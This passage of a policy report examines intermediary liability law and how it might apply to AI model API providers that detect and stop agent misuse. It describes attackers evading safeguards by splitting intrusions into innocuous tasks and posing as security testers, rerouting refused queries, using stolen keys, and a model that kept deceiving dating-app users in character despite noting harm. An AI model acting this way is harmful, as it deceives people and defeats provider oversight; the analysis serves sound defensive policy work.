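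Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, tested how reliable the notices are. They and a team of law graduates reviewed by hand a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, which were made over six months and mostly sent to Google's web search. The sample contained about 1,800 requests, all from 2013, according to Karaganis and Urban (2015) in *The rise of the robo notice*.

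Nearly 30 per cent of the requests were of questionable validity. In about 4 per cent, the material didn't match the work that the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million mismatches in the full set. Another 15 per cent may not have identified the work or the copy well enough. About 7 per cent raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism.

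A questionable request can still be valid, because a badly completed notice may concern a film that was in fact pirated. The mismatches are the clearest errors. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also objects that most of the notices in the sample were sent to Google. This does limit the finding, since Urban and colleagues report that most of the services they surveyed receive few notices and have people review them. Google helped fund Urban and colleagues' study but had no control over its methods or results.

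Automation wasn't the only cause of bad notices. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, which came mainly from individuals and small businesses, 70 per cent raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of them. Without her requests, the figure was 38 per cent, according to WILMap, a Stanford project on the liability of intermediaries.

TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search received more than 5 billion copyright removal requests in 2025, compared with 250,000 notices a year fifteen years earlier. Google removed about 54 per cent of the addresses. Another 35 per cent weren't in its index yet, so it blocked them in advance. Only about 3 per cent led to no action because Google found a problem with the request. One company, Link-Busters, sent 3.2 billion of the requests, and its record is good because it concentrates on a small group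 of pirate sites. This suggests that platforms could make notices more trustworthy by handling them faster when the sender has been right before.

### YouTube's automated claims

Some platforms do much more than the DMCA requires. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings supplied by approved copyright owners and makes a claim when it finds a match. The owner can block the video or take its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that owners chose the revenue for more than 90 per cent of claims. This removes much of the conflict over takedowns.

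Uploaders disputed only 0.51 per cent of the claims, but that amounted to 12.8 million disputes, and uploaders won about 67 per cent of them, or roughly 8.7 million. A claim expires if the claimant doesn't respond to a dispute within 30 days, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, so some of those wins may be weak evidence that the uploader was right.

Many wrong claims may also go undisputed. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos. Its over-enforcement rate, for flagging videos it should have left alone, was 45 per cent, and so was its under-enforcement rate. These rates describe the test videos, which may be much harder to classify than a typical upload. Even so, the contrast with the 0.51 per cent shows that regulators shouldn't use a lack of complaints to measure accuracy.

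Bechtold and colleagues blame Content ID's problems more on YouTube's rules about who may use it than on the matching technology. Copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to, cause much of the over-enforcement, while independent labels get less protection than major ones. A shared blacklist of suspected AI-agent operators would be open to similar false claims if members could add names without evidence.

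The effort required to complain also seems to affect how often people do it. Uploaders appealed 9.9 per cent of removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's ordinary web form, about twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. The stakes also differ, because a removal takes the whole video down, whereas most Content ID claims leave it online. An operator who loses access to a model has more at stake than most uploaders and would probably complain more often.

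### FOSTA: liability for a named harm

Congress made an exception to Section 230 in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The law made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards that they are contributing to sex trafficking. Victims of these aggravated offences can sue for damages.

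Congress passed the bill on 21 March 2018, and Craigslist removed its entire personals section two days later, according to *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* by Zeng, Danaher and Smith. Advertisements for commercial sex had dominated the section, but people looking for an ordinary date lost it too. Craigslist earned little from personals and faced potentially ruinous liability, so closing the section was much safer than trying to sort the advertisements.

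Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA was enacted, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). These dates contradict the common claim, made by Shah (2026) in *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, that the law also closed Backpage. Section 230 had never protected platforms from federal criminal law, and prosecutors charged seven of the people behind Backpage under existing racketeering and money-laundering statutes.

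Prosecutors continued to prefer the older statutes. By March 2021 they had brought only one case for an aggravated FOSTA offence. In an earlier case, a judge had acquitted the defendant on a lesser FOSTA charge. No victim had received restitution or damages under the law's new provisions, and a court had dismissed the only civil claim. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still fairly new and that the older charges worked well.

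The market for commercial sex recovered after Backpage and Craigslist's personals closed. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) summarises a study by Zeng and colleagues, which found that the number of advertisements fell but then bounced back, spread across more sites. Many of these sites were offshore and could still reach American customers. Goldman concludes that the study found essentially no benefits from FOSTA, though it measures the combined effect of the two closures. GAO considers it impossible to separate the law's effect from that of the Backpage seizure because they came so close together.

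The move abroad also made investigations harder. Backpage had generally responded to legal requests, and the police knew how to use it. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and find sex-trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after the site closed. Foreign platforms may ignore American requests, and going through their governments can take months or years.

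Some evidence suggests that the closures harmed sex workers. Shah cites a survey in which 73 per cent of 98 sex workers felt less economically stable after Backpage closed, and 33.8 per cent reported more violence from clients. Respondents also said they were less able to screen clients. But the researchers recruited them through social media and activist networks, so people angry about the closures may have been more likely to take part. Another study linked online prostitution advertisements to fewer homicides of women, but *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* challenges its methods.

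Nobody knows whether FOSTA reduced trafficking, because there is no reliable count of trafficking victims advertised online before or after the law. Lawmakers who require AI firms to prevent a new harm should start measuring that harm before the requirement takes effect.

### Deadlines and appeals in Europe

European lawmakers have put more weight on how a platform makes decisions. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. They had to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. They could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures in handling complaints, but not for single mistakes.

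YouTube and Twitter left up most of the content reported to them under Germany's NetzDG law in the first half of 2018, according to their own reports, although critics had expected platforms to delete nearly everything that anyone reported. YouTube received about 215,000 complaints and removed 27 per cent of the items. Twitter received about 265,000 and acted on 11 per cent. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items, partly because its NetzDG form was hard to find, and the German authorities fined it €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints.

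These figures don't show whether NetzDG led to over-removal, since a platform could reject most complaints and still delete many lawful posts. Platforms also applied their own rules first, and those often ban more than the law does. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, looked at deleted comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in 2023. It judged almost 99 per cent or more of those in Germany to be lawful. But the share was about 95 per cent in Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG, and the people who run a page can delete comments too. Most of the lawful comments would therefore probably have disappeared even without NetzDG.

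NetzDG originally gave users no right to have a removal reviewed. Germany added one in 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which largely replaced NetzDG in 2024, goes further. When a hosting service removes content or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must give the user its reasons. Larger platforms must also offer a free internal appeal and may not leave the decision to software alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. Platforms must suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices.

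The European Commission publishes platforms' statements of reasons in a database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social networks submitted in its first 100 days. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most problems at X, formerly Twitter. At that volume, most statements have to be standard text, which can notify a user that something has happened but doesn't prove that anyone thought about the case.

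Appeals could do more than automated notices to change a platform's decisions because they cost the platform money. Under strict liability, the model API provider in the earlier worked example refuses flagged customers because it would lose about $51 on each one it investigated. If explaining refusals and hearing appeals cost more than that per refusal, the provider would do better to investigate first. An automated notice costs almost nothing, so it would not change the provider's incentives.

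### Taamneh and Cox: the limits of liability without a new law

Where no specific statute applies, a victim in the United States usually has to show that the supplier shares responsibility for the user's wrongdoing. Two unanimous Supreme Court decisions have made this difficult.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The companies knew that ISIS supporters used their services and, the family argued, did too little to remove them. The court held that this wasn't enough, because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, and their recommendation algorithms treated ISIS content like any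 other. The court left room for liability where a supplier gives more direct help or treats a wrongdoer unusually well.

The facts of *Cox v. Sony* (2026) were much worse for the supplier. Cox, an internet service provider, had received notices of more than 160,000 instances of apparent infringement on its subscribers' connections, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It kept serving subscribers it knew to be repeat infringers. An earlier ruling had denied Cox the DMCA's safe harbour because it had no reasonable policy for dropping such subscribers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

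The Supreme Court overturned the finding of liability against Cox on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains that a supplier is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement. To prove intent, a claimant must show that the supplier either induced the infringement, for example by marketing its service to pirates, or tailored the service to infringement. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox hadn't promoted unlawful ones, so it was not liable for continuing to serve particular subscribers it knew would infringe. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the ruling seems to abandon the lower courts' test, under which a supplier was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

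Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left open other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers now have little reason to meet the conditions of the DMCA's safe harbour. The majority replied that the safe harbour is only a defence and doesn't create any liability.

Sotomayor's warning matters for laws on AI agents because a safe harbour gives a firm a reason to keep logs or close dangerous accounts only if the firm would otherwise face a real risk of liability. If Congress offered AI firms protection in return for monitoring, many could reasonably decide they were already safe from liability.

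Suppose a company sells a general-purpose coding agent and learns that one customer has used it to hack a hospital. If courts followed the reasoning of *Taamneh* and *Cox*, continuing to serve that customer would probably not make the company a participant in the next hack. Its legal position would be much weaker if it had advertised the agent to criminals, built it to evade fraud checks or helped the customer choose a target.

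The two rulings don't protect the company from every claim. *Cox* concerns copyright, and *Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute, although its account of aiding and abetting draws on general principles. Both are about responsibility for somebody else's act. A victim could still argue that the company itself was negligent or that its product was defective, and neither claim requires the company to have shared the wrongdoer's intention. It is uncertain whether such claims would succeed for this kind of harm.

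A provider's pricing could also affect its liability. Vicarious liability is a separate ground that applies when a supplier profits directly from infringement it could stop. A lower court found that Cox was not vicariously liable because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that finding. Many model API providers charge by use, so they earn more when an agent works longer. That wouldn't prove that they profit directly from misuse, but they couldn't use Cox's flat-fee argument.

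The court also observed that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to create this kind of liability. A statute on AI suppliers would need to state what level of knowledge triggers the duty to act.

### More liability, or too much censorship?

The main argument against such a statute comes from free-speech law. If the state makes one party liable for another's speech, the liable party will suppress lawful speech to protect itself. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made booksellers strictly liable for obscene books. Under such a rule, a bookseller would stock only the books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones.

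This is a more serious form of Hamdani's over-blocking problem, because it harms readers as well as authors. Liability can also let a government indirectly suppress speech that the constitution stops it from banning. Craigslist's closure of its personals section illustrates the effect on lawful speech.

Spier and Van Loo think that courts and legislators have given such fears too much weight. Automated monitoring, which was hardly an option in 1996, now makes prevention feasible. They also question whether liability always holds back innovation. They cite Galasso and Luo's research on medical devices, which found that, on average, high liability increased demand for new technology more than it discouraged inventors. Doctors who fear lawsuits buy safer equipment, and AI providers might likewise buy better tools for detecting misuse if they feared lawsuits.

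The evidence from copyright supports only part of the argument for making platforms gatekeepers. YouTube's Content ID shows that a platform can afford to check billions of items, but its errors show that such a system can still treat many people wrongly. A platform has little reason to check carefully on behalf of a user who brings in a few cents.

Their case is stronger against complete immunity than for broad liability. Grindr's failure to act on repeated complaints from an identified victim is hard to defend on free speech grounds, and a duty to investigate such complaints would have put little lawful speech at risk. FOSTA carried a possible 25-year sentence and didn't specify any steps that would protect a platform from liability. Lawmakers can choose a rule between immunity and broad liability by requiring intermediaries to investigate credible complaints and hear the customer's side.

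### From posts to agents' actions

Collateral censorship is a weaker objection to rules about what agents do. Breaking into a hospital's network isn't protected speech, even though an agent does it by writing commands, and neither is fraud. But the objection is stronger if a law makes providers restrict what a model may explain. A provider that feared liability for intrusions might refuse to discuss software flaws at all, and students and security staff would lose useful information. A duty that applies when an agent starts probing somebody's network carries less of this risk than one that applies when a user asks how such attacks work.

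Like online platforms, AI providers have difficulty telling lawful from unlawful conduct. A platform often can't see the licence that would make a video lawful, just as a provider can't see the contract behind a security test. Providers should therefore expect many false alarms, but the error rates for copyright notices don't show how many, because those notices come from owners looking for copies of their own work, and no similar group looks for misused agents.

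Delay can do more harm with AI agents than with online content, whether the mistake is failing to stop an attack or suspending a legitimate customer. A platform that wrongly removes a video can restore it two weeks later, often with little lasting damage, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. That risk justifies letting a provider suspend an agent during an apparent attack and hear the customer afterwards. The appeal should be much faster than the DMCA's, because a business whose agents handle its orders could lose its customers in two weeks.

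The displacement that followed FOSTA may be the most relevant finding. The market recovered even though advertisers had to find another website with enough visitors to be worth using. Moving may be easier for an operator running an open-weight model, who doesn't need an audience. The police could also lose evidence, because a commercial provider can keep records and answer a warrant, while an operator who runs the model on their own machine can delete the logs.

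## Model API providers

An agent calls its model at every step, so the firm that runs the model can detect misuse as it happens and stop it. A bank usually sees a crime only afterwards, from the resulting payments. Model API providers are therefore the obvious first candidates for a gatekeeping duty against intrusion, which payment firms and app stores can do little to prevent. Their effectiveness would depend on what they can infer from the requests they receive and how easily a rejected operator can get a model elsewhere.

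### What a provider can see

Each request to the provider contains the agent's instructions, a record of the work so far and the results of its latest actions. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which is an instruction for the harness to take an action such as running a program or opening a web page. In an intrusion, the provider's machines therefore handle the agent's commands and much of what the victim's network sends back.

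Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that developers know a model's limitations but not how customers will use it, and that nobody in the supply chain has complete information. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the project. Their argument holds for a developer that hands over a finished model. A firm that runs the model itself learns much more about how customers use it, but often not enough to tell what they intend.

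Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators told the model that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Real testers make the same requests. Anthropic eventually detected the group from its sustained pattern of activity.

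Fraud can be even harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. A fake shop's requests would probably look just as ordinary, since honest shops also ask for product descriptions and polite replies to customers.

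Wrongdoers can also divide their work among several companies, so each provider sees only its own part. The dating studio used Claude for the conversations, a different model to suggest replies for its human staff, and another to make profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that an operation may use different models at different stages.

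Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests. Many have good reasons, such as a duty of confidentiality to patients or clients. But Anthropic found that a platform had used such a service to hide what life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude were asking. A provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones, which is how investigators often work out the purpose of a series of innocent-looking steps.

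Even without the content of requests, a provider has traffic records. At its peak, the 2025 espionage campaign made several requests a second, which no human could have typed. Much more data went into the model than came out as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was sorting through stolen files. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) recommends that providers use network data to identify services that pool many accounts. These signals are evidence of automation or concealment but not of crime, because a software company's agents also send requests around the clock and many honest people hide their location.

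Unlike online platforms, providers can see an operation while someone is still preparing it. Anthropic says it often disrupted propaganda campaigns before they found an audience. But it can't see what happens once the material leaves its service, and it found one Russian operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators.

### How quickly providers have stopped misuse

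The 2025 espionage campaign had about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The attackers would have needed a skilled team to do the same work by hand, so losing access to the model would have set them back badly.

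Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it over the next ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers worked undetected. According to Anthropic, posing as security testers let the attackers avoid detection long enough to launch the campaign.

Ten days is a long time compared with how quickly recent attacks unfold. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Bans that follow an investigation can protect later targets but usually come too late for the first. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into the internal systems of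 at least 14.

Automated blocks work much faster. Providers run classifiers, programs that label requests as dangerous and can stop the model from answering. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application because the proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous. That alert led investigators to the life-sciences platform. The classifier stopped the requests within moments, and staff investigated the organisation behind them. The same division of labour would suit intrusions, with software pausing an agent and a person deciding what to do about the customer.

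The other large providers report similar disruptions, though fewer of them involve agents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned for writing covert political posts. The posts got almost no response from real people, so the bans may have prevented little harm. Google reported in May 2026 that it had disabled the assets behind Android malware that sent Gemini a description of the victim's screen and used the reply to choose what to press next. Malware of this kind stops working properly without a model, but these operators could remotely switch theirs to new credentials. Google's latest notice, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published in November, describes attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

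Google also found what it believes is the first case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. It doesn't think they used Gemini, so being a model provider didn't help it find the exploit. Google's security researchers discovered it and worked with the software's maker, which may have prevented a mass attack.

These reports show that providers can stop some serious misuse, but not how much. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they benefit from looking vigilant. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable ones, not typical ones. Undetected attacks never appear in the reports. Lawmakers could get better evidence with little effort by requiring providers to give three dates for each serious case: when the misuse began, when the company noticed it, and when it ended.

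### Identity checks and tiered access

Most people can buy access to a model with an email address and a payment card. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, its systems can require the customer to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This costs much less than verifying every customer, and most honest customers never have to prove their identity.

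Such a check stops casual offenders and makes bans harder to evade, but professionals can often get around it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who created verified accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and who also tricked people into completing real identity checks so that he could take over their verified sessions. There is no obvious reason these methods would fail against an AI company. Confirming who a user is also reveals little about their purpose. For example, the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases were working researchers, some at state-supported institutions, and Anthropic doesn't assert that they meant any harm.

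Under tiered access, the provider offers everyone a model with strict safeguards and gives a more capable or less restricted one only to customers it has vetted. The few customers who need a sensitive ability come forward and prove that they are entitled to it. A security firm, for example, can supply its contracts and client references, and has good reason to do so. The provider therefore does not have to search all its customers for the few who are dangerous, which produces many false alarms when wrongdoers are rare.

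Anthropic restricted access to its models' hacking ability in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with either model. All the intrusions it reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

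This is encouraging but weak evidence for tiered access. The restricted models had few users, Fable had been on sale for less than three months by the end of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. A better sign comes from the Chinese AI company Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers, a practice called distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model, expressly because it considered their safeguards weaker.

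Anthropic has concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities in biology. Its classifiers aim to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and they let through most requests in two cases of toxin research. The same research could lead to a painkiller or a poison, so a classifier strict enough to block work on the poison would also block work on the painkiller. Anthropic argues that providers need to know each customer's identity and institution, and to keep some data so that they can spot misuse later.

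Vetting has drawbacks. A university laboratory or a large security firm can easily document its work, but a self-taught researcher who finds software flaws at home may have nothing to show. Trusted programmes also attract criminals. Anthropic reports that some have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but a single careless partner could make such a restriction ineffective.

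### Where a banned operator can go

Operators often return after a ban. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-sciences platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform further on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Google describes tools that register accounts automatically and pool them, so that losing any one account hardly matters. Bans work much better when the provider can link an operator's accounts and remove the whole group.

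An operator can also switch to a less careful provider. The life-sciences platform automatically sent questions that Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model, and Zhipu did the same manually. As long as customers can switch this easily, the least careful provider determines how well the public is protected, and stricter safeguards mostly protect the company that adopts them. This is the best argument for applying a duty to the whole industry. The leading companies already do much of what a law might require, so most of the benefit would come from changes at the others.

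Stolen and resold access is harder to police, because the provider's customer isn't the wrongdoer. Customers connect their software to a model with an API key, which works like a password and determines who pays. Criminals collect keys that companies have accidentally left in public code or apps, then use them or sell them to unauthorised resellers. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one of their victims to attack other organisations for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month.

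A thief with a stolen API key gets free computing power, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Checking the owner's identity would not help, because the owner is an honest company. The provider can cancel the key without closing the account, and the owner can usually create another within minutes. A duty to look for stolen keys would therefore burden innocent customers much less than most forms of gatekeeping.

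Resellers also mix good and bad customers together. Anthropic banned one reseller that was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A law could require authorised resellers to identify their own customers and pass on enough information for the provider to trace misuse. Such a law would do nothing about covert resellers, which hide from the provider. Their customers also take a risk. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model, and its software stole the buyers' credentials.

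The most important alternative to a provider's API is an open-weight model, which people can run without a provider. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and this gap protects the public mainly from new abilities. If a new closed model is the first that can reliably find unknown flaws in a certain kind of software, the software's makers can work on finding and fixing those flaws before an open-weight model catches up. A duty on providers helps preserve this head start, but the head start has to be renewed with every generation of models and is useful only if defenders use the time.

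The gap gives much less protection against ordinary attacks. The intrusions in Anthropic's 2026 report relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and none required Anthropic's most capable models. Once open-weight models match the models those attackers used, a competent operator can run similar attacks without using an API provider. The NCSC's warning about cheap open models suggests that some operators already do.

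Distillation may be narrowing the gap. Anthropic says Alibaba, which publishes open-weight models, conducted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train its own models on the answers. Distillation transfers Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models, so lawmakers should want other evidence of how much distillation narrows the gap.

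Still, wrongdoers steal keys, pay resellers and disguise their location to use closed models, even though they could download an open-weight model for free. Both of the groups that OpenAI described in its June report used ChatGPT, although OpenAI had earlier reported that China's covert online operations emphasise locally run Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't determine why the groups used ChatGPT. Closed models may be better at the task or more convenient. Either way, losing access to them would hinder many wrongdoers, even if it stopped only some of them.

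### Honest customers who lose access

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives how many accounts the company banned in the first half of 2026 and how many appeals it received and granted. An earlier edition covers bans in the previous six months, and a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, repeats the company's appeal figures for that period.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
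|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods, and successful appeals rose about twenty-five-fold. Roughly 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed in both periods, so appeals grew in line with bans. Successful appeals grew faster because Anthropic granted about three times as large a share of appeals. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or become more willing to correct them. Some appeals may also have carried over from one period to the next.

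Anthropic overturned 0.4 per cent of all its bans, which probably understates its error rate for real people. Many of the banned accounts were probably fakes that nobody would bother to defend, and some honest users give up without appealing, as YouTube's uploaders seem to. Anthropic also doesn't break the figures down by reason. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated breaches of its usage policy, accounts created in unsupported places and other violations of its terms as grounds for a ban, and only some of these relate to dangerous misuse. The figures do show that Anthropic restored about 230 accounts a day that it had banned.

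The harm from a mistaken ban depends on who loses access. In a forum post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, someone at an agricultural company complained that Anthropic had banned the whole organisation without giving a reason, and that its administrators could no longer see their bills. The writer wondered whether conversations about fertiliser, which can also be an ingredient of explosives, had caused the ban, and said that nobody at Anthropic had replied. The story is one-sided and unverified, but a company that doesn't know why it lost its account can't correct a misunderstanding or avoid another ban.

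Security researchers are probably more likely than most customers to be wrongly refused or banned. They ask models to find weaknesses and write code that exploits them, and the attackers in the 2025 campaign pretended to do the same work. The more a provider distrusts that claim, the more often it will refuse people who are telling the truth. Anthropic's totals don't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to researchers, and they leave out refusals, which don't close an account. A regulator would need both numbers to judge whether a provider was being too cautious.

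A wrongly banned developer can usually switch to another model quickly. That would change if providers shared blacklists, or if one company's model were so much better that developers couldn't compete without it. A business that has built its agents around one model may also need weeks to test a replacement.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

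Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself devotes relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, but that the accompanying code of practice requires extensive measures. The code is voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The code's examples of possible safeguards include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and limiting API access to vetted users. Developers can choose among these examples, so the code doesn't impose a general duty to screen customers.

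The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable when a defect causes injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm. This could matter when an outsider hijacks an agent by exploiting a weakness in it.

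The directive will be much less useful to victims of directed misuse. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital couldn't recover the cost of a break-in. A shopper who lost £80 to a fake shop couldn't recover the money either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. And it is far from clear that a court would call a model defective for competently doing what a criminal asked.

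California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws address catastrophes, which California defines as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, and most frauds and break-ins do far less harm than that.

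| Law | Main duty relevant to misuse | Requires customer screening? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | No, though the code suggests vetted access as an option |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate individuals harmed by a defective product | No |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | No |

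The AI Act's rules on systemic risk and the two state laws also apply to companies that develop models. They generally don't cover a firm that only hosts someone else's open-weight model and sells access to it, even though that firm can see its customers' requests as well as any developer can. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for new legislation, takes a similar approach. Its proposed duties for developers include testing for catastrophic risks, bringing in outside evaluators, disclosing incidents and being accountable to government.

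### What a duty on providers should cover

The case for a legal duty is much stronger for intrusion than for fraud. The victim of an intrusion is usually an outsider with no influence over the provider, and the agent's tool calls contain distinctive evidence of the attack, which is not true of a fake shop. Even a mediocre open-weight model can write a fake shop's pages. For fraud, requiring providers to investigate specific operations reported by a payment firm, the police or a victim would be more sensible than expecting providers to find them themselves.

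Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell models about their illnesses, their employers' plans and their legal troubles, and a duty to monitor would give providers a reason to keep and read more of it. The distillation cases illustrate how much a provider can learn by accident. Anthropic says that Chinese AI companies passed it their own customers' requests without telling the customers, and that these requests included surveillance footage used to track one person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. A government that could freely demand such material would have a powerful means of surveillance.

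Lawmakers can limit the damage to privacy by separating the checking of requests from their storage. A provider can run a classifier on each request and discard the content unless the classifier flags it, even for customers with zero data retention. This would miss some attacks that look harmful only across several days of requests. Customers who want the most dangerous abilities could reasonably be required to accept longer retention, while everybody else kept the stronger privacy protection. The police should need a warrant to see content, as they would for a person's letters.

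A duty could also favour the largest companies. Anthropic and Google have teams of investigators, which a ten-person company selling access to a specialised model can't afford. Basing the duty on what a model can do would help, because a small firm whose model is useless for hacking would have little to monitor. Regulators should also watch how large providers use their discretion. Anthropic's report treats distillation by competitors as misuse, alongside espionage and fraud. Whatever the merits of that view, a law should define misuse narrowly enough that a company can't use compliance as a pretext to exclude a rival.

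If the duty to monitor fell on anyone who supplies a model, nobody could lawfully publish an open-weight model, because a developer can't monitor a copy running on a stranger's computer. That would hurt researchers, small businesses and people who don't want to share their data with a large company. Placing the duty on firms that run models for other people would let developers keep publishing, while still covering every company that sells access to an open-weight model. An operator who wanted to escape monitoring would then have to obtain a suitable machine and set up the model personally. Many would rent that machine from a cloud host, which is another possible gatekeeper.

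Such a duty should require providers to suspend an agent when its actions point to a break-in, and to hear the customer's side within hours. Providers should check customers' identities when there are signs of abuse, and vet them in advance only for the few abilities that could do exceptional harm. As with banks, providers should be penalised for failing to run a serious programme against misuse, since even a careful provider will sometimes mistake an attacker for a security tester.

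## Cloud hosts

When an operator uses an open-weight model on a rented machine to break into a computer system, the cloud host may be the only commercial supplier still able to stop the attack.

### Ordinary servers and AI chips

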